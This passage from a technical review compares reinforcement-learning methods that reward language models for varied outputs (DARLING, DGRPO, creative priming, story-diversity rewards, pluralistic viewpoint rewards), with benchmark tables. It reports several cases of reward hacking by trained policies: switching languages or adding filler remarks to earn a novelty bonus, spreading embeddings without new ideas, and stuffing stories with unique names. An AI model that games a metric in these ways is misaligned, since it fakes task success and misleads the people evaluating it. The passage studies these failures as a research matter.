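Leaving out the division accounts for more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's quality gain over GRPO, but the gain in variety requires both changes. Quality appeared to drop only on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, where the win rate fell from 33.9 percent with GRPO to 31.1 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

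DARLING still subtracts the group mean, so Gao and colleagues' analysis applies to it. Their calculations suggest why DARLING worked anyway. With a same-or-different measure like DARLING's, ordinary mean subtraction in groups of eight reaches 93 percent of the group reward that Team-GRPO achieves, compared with only 70 percent when quality is graded and distances are continuous.

Multiplying distinctness by a raw Bradley-Terry score causes the same problem as in trust-anchored gating. If a prompt's offset pushes the scores of two equally good answers to −1, the more distinct answer gets the lower reward, and the policy learns to produce similar answers. Subtracting the group mean afterward doesn't help, because the multiplication has already mixed the offset with distinctness.

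The equivalence classifier agreed with human labels on only 78 percent of 100 test pairs, which leaves errors for a policy to exploit. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the classifier with a cruder measure, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. On chat prompts, this gave almost the same AlpacaEval score, 53.8 percent, but only 3.59 distinct answers. In mathematics, the policy often earned the bonus by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its single-attempt accuracy was 22.5 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for GRPO and 26.9 percent for DARLING with a classifier for solution strategies.

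Multiplying quality and distinctness instead of adding them mattered less in practice. Normalizing the two separately and then adding them gave 53.2 percent on AlpacaEval and 5.23 distinct answers.

### DGRPO and drifting style

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, compare DARLING with another product, Diversified GRPO (DGRPO). Its reward is

σ( (score − T)/τ ) · average embedding distance from the other answers

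where σ is the logistic function, T = −5 and τ = 1. The first factor is always positive, so negative scores can't reverse the bonus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and sampled 64 answers to each NoveltyBench prompt. A larger Qwen model graded quality out of 100. The table also includes a version of DGRPO that multiplies in each answer's distance from the untrained model's answers.

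| | Quality | Embedding distance (× 100) | Distinct answers out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.5 | 12.3 | 18.1 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| DGRPO | 87.5 | 26.0 | 37.1 |
| DGRPO, also rewarding distance from the untrained model | 77.3 | 34.0 | 33.4 |
| Creative priming | 88.2 | 31.2 | 39.5 |

DGRPO doubled the number of distinct answers but lowered quality by 3 points. Adding the extra reward for distance lowered quality by another 10 points. It also raised embedding distance further while reducing the number of distinct answers, which suggests that the policy had learned to spread out its embeddings without producing more ideas. Increasing the group size from 8 to 64 answers made this worse, with quality falling to 69.1 and distinct answers to 24.5.

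DGRPO's quality factor probably allows much of the decline. Gao and colleagues used the same Skywork reward model and centered their conversion at 12.7, based on an untrained model's answers. With DGRPO's settings, a score of 12.7 gives a factor of almost exactly 1, and a score of 2.7 still gives 0.9995. A change that made a policy's answers slightly more distant from one another could therefore lower its reward-model score by 10 points with almost no penalty.

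Training also changed the models' styles. When asked what a time traveler notices first, the DGRPO model wrote one terse line about neon and advertisements, and the DARLING model wrote a long, bulleted analysis. Albalak and colleagues found these styles across all the prompts. A style that all of a model's answers share adds no variety, but a reader comparing the model with its predecessor may mistake it for originality.

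DARLING added little variety in this test. One possible reason is the division by the standard deviation, which Albalak and colleagues include in their description of GRPO for all models. In Li and colleagues' experiment, DARLING also lost much of its variety when it used this division.

Creative priming leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short hint for it. The trainer samples eight answers for each hint and rewards the hint partly for the variety among them. Each hint has its own variety score, so subtracting the mean over hints doesn't cancel it. The method requires generating an extra text for every answer.

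### Genre, style, tone and names in short stories

General distance measures don't specify which differences matter. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) reward variety in genre, narrative style, tone and the names in a story. A language model assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three styles and one of three tones, and the reward favors an even spread of these labels across a group of ten stories. To avoid rewarding badly broken stories for being different, the variety bonus goes only to stories that pass at least two of three basic checks: following the prompt, reaching an ending and containing no comments to the user.

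The name reward was easy to exploit. For each name in a story, it takes the share of other stories that use the same name. It then averages these shares, subtracts the average from one, and raises the result to the fifth power. A story with two names, one of which appears in all ten stories, gets 0.5⁵ = 0.03. Adding eight names that no other story uses raises this to 0.9⁵ = 0.59, although the common name is still there. The policy learned to add such names, and unique names per group rose from 28 to 62. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos then limited how many names count in the average to the number the untrained model typically uses. Unique names fell to 26 per group, and repeated names fell from 4.7 to 1.5. Training also shortened the stories, so they added a penalty for stories shorter than the original average.

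The tone reward can give the rarest tone the lowest score, even though the group needs more stories with that tone. If five stories are somber, four humorous and one neutral, the formula gives each somber story 0.83, each humorous story 1 and the neutral story 0.67, because the neutral tone is furthest from an even share. This flaw may be part of the reason GRPO alone left the average share of tones covered unchanged at 60.3 percent when applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

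The full method first trains the model on published fiction. The table averages the shares of genres, styles and tones that appear in each group.

| Llama 8B | Categories covered | Complete stories | Stories that follow the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 72.6% | 99.7% |
| Fiction only | 55.7% | 11.1% | 99.5% |
| GRPO only | 47.8% | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| Fiction, then GRPO | 67.2% | 98.5% | 98.1% |

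Most of the gain in variety required both stages. The measured loss of quality is small, but these checks are easy to pass and don't assess how well a story is written. Three people also rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts. They gave the full method 4.02 out of 5 for quality and 3.87 for variety, compared with 4.01 and 2.82 for an earlier method, DQO. The raters didn't compare the stories with the untrained model's, so their scores can't show whether training reduced literary quality.

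Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also replaced their variety reward with embedding distance. After the fiction stage, this raised the distance from 0.174 to 0.230 but reduced the average share of styles covered from 68 to 54 percent. Embeddings can therefore move apart while the stories become more alike in a way readers would notice. The four-part reward can also miss similarities, since a somber fantasy and a humorous thriller can share the same plot.

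### Several viewpoints in one answer

Variety can also lie within a single answer. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train models to present several defensible views on a moral or social question. The title refers to the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable at a given time.

The model lists its viewpoints and then summarizes them. A sentence-similarity model compares the list with a set of reference viewpoints, which a language model wrote and people reviewed. An answer earns up to 1.5 points for the share of references it covers, up to 0.3 for the share of its own viewpoints that are distinct, and up to 0.2 for format. Each score depends only on the answer being graded, so subtracting GRPO's group mean doesn't cancel it, but the policy also has no incentive to vary its list from one sample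 to the next.

A policy can raise coverage by listing more viewpoints, since some of them may match the reference viewpoints. Answers kept getting longer after step 20 without the distinctness reward, but their length stabilized with it. Too much weight on distinctness leads the policy to list fewer viewpoints, because an answer with only one viewpoint is already perfectly distinct. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions with five reference viewpoints. A separate language-inference model measured coverage.

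| Weight of coverage to distinctness | Coverage score | Distinct viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 53.9 | 91.4% |
| 5 to 1 | 54.6 | 97.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 48.8 | 98.5% |
| 1 to 1 | 43.7 | 99.0% |

Similarity models also make false matches when viewpoints share wording from the question. Fu and colleagues therefore mask common words from the prompt and match a viewpoint to a reference only if each is the other's best match. Without this matching rule, the coverage score fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

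On all the test questions from the same dataset, training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's coverage score from 27.2, when it was only told to give several views, to 46.7. On a benchmark from another source, its score rose only from 0.326 to 0.359, so much of the improvement may be specific to the kind of viewpoints in the training data. GPT-5.4 rated the trained model's answers higher for qualities such as clarity, depth and factual accuracy (4.54 compared with 4.14). The reward doesn't measure whether the claims supporting a viewpoint are true.
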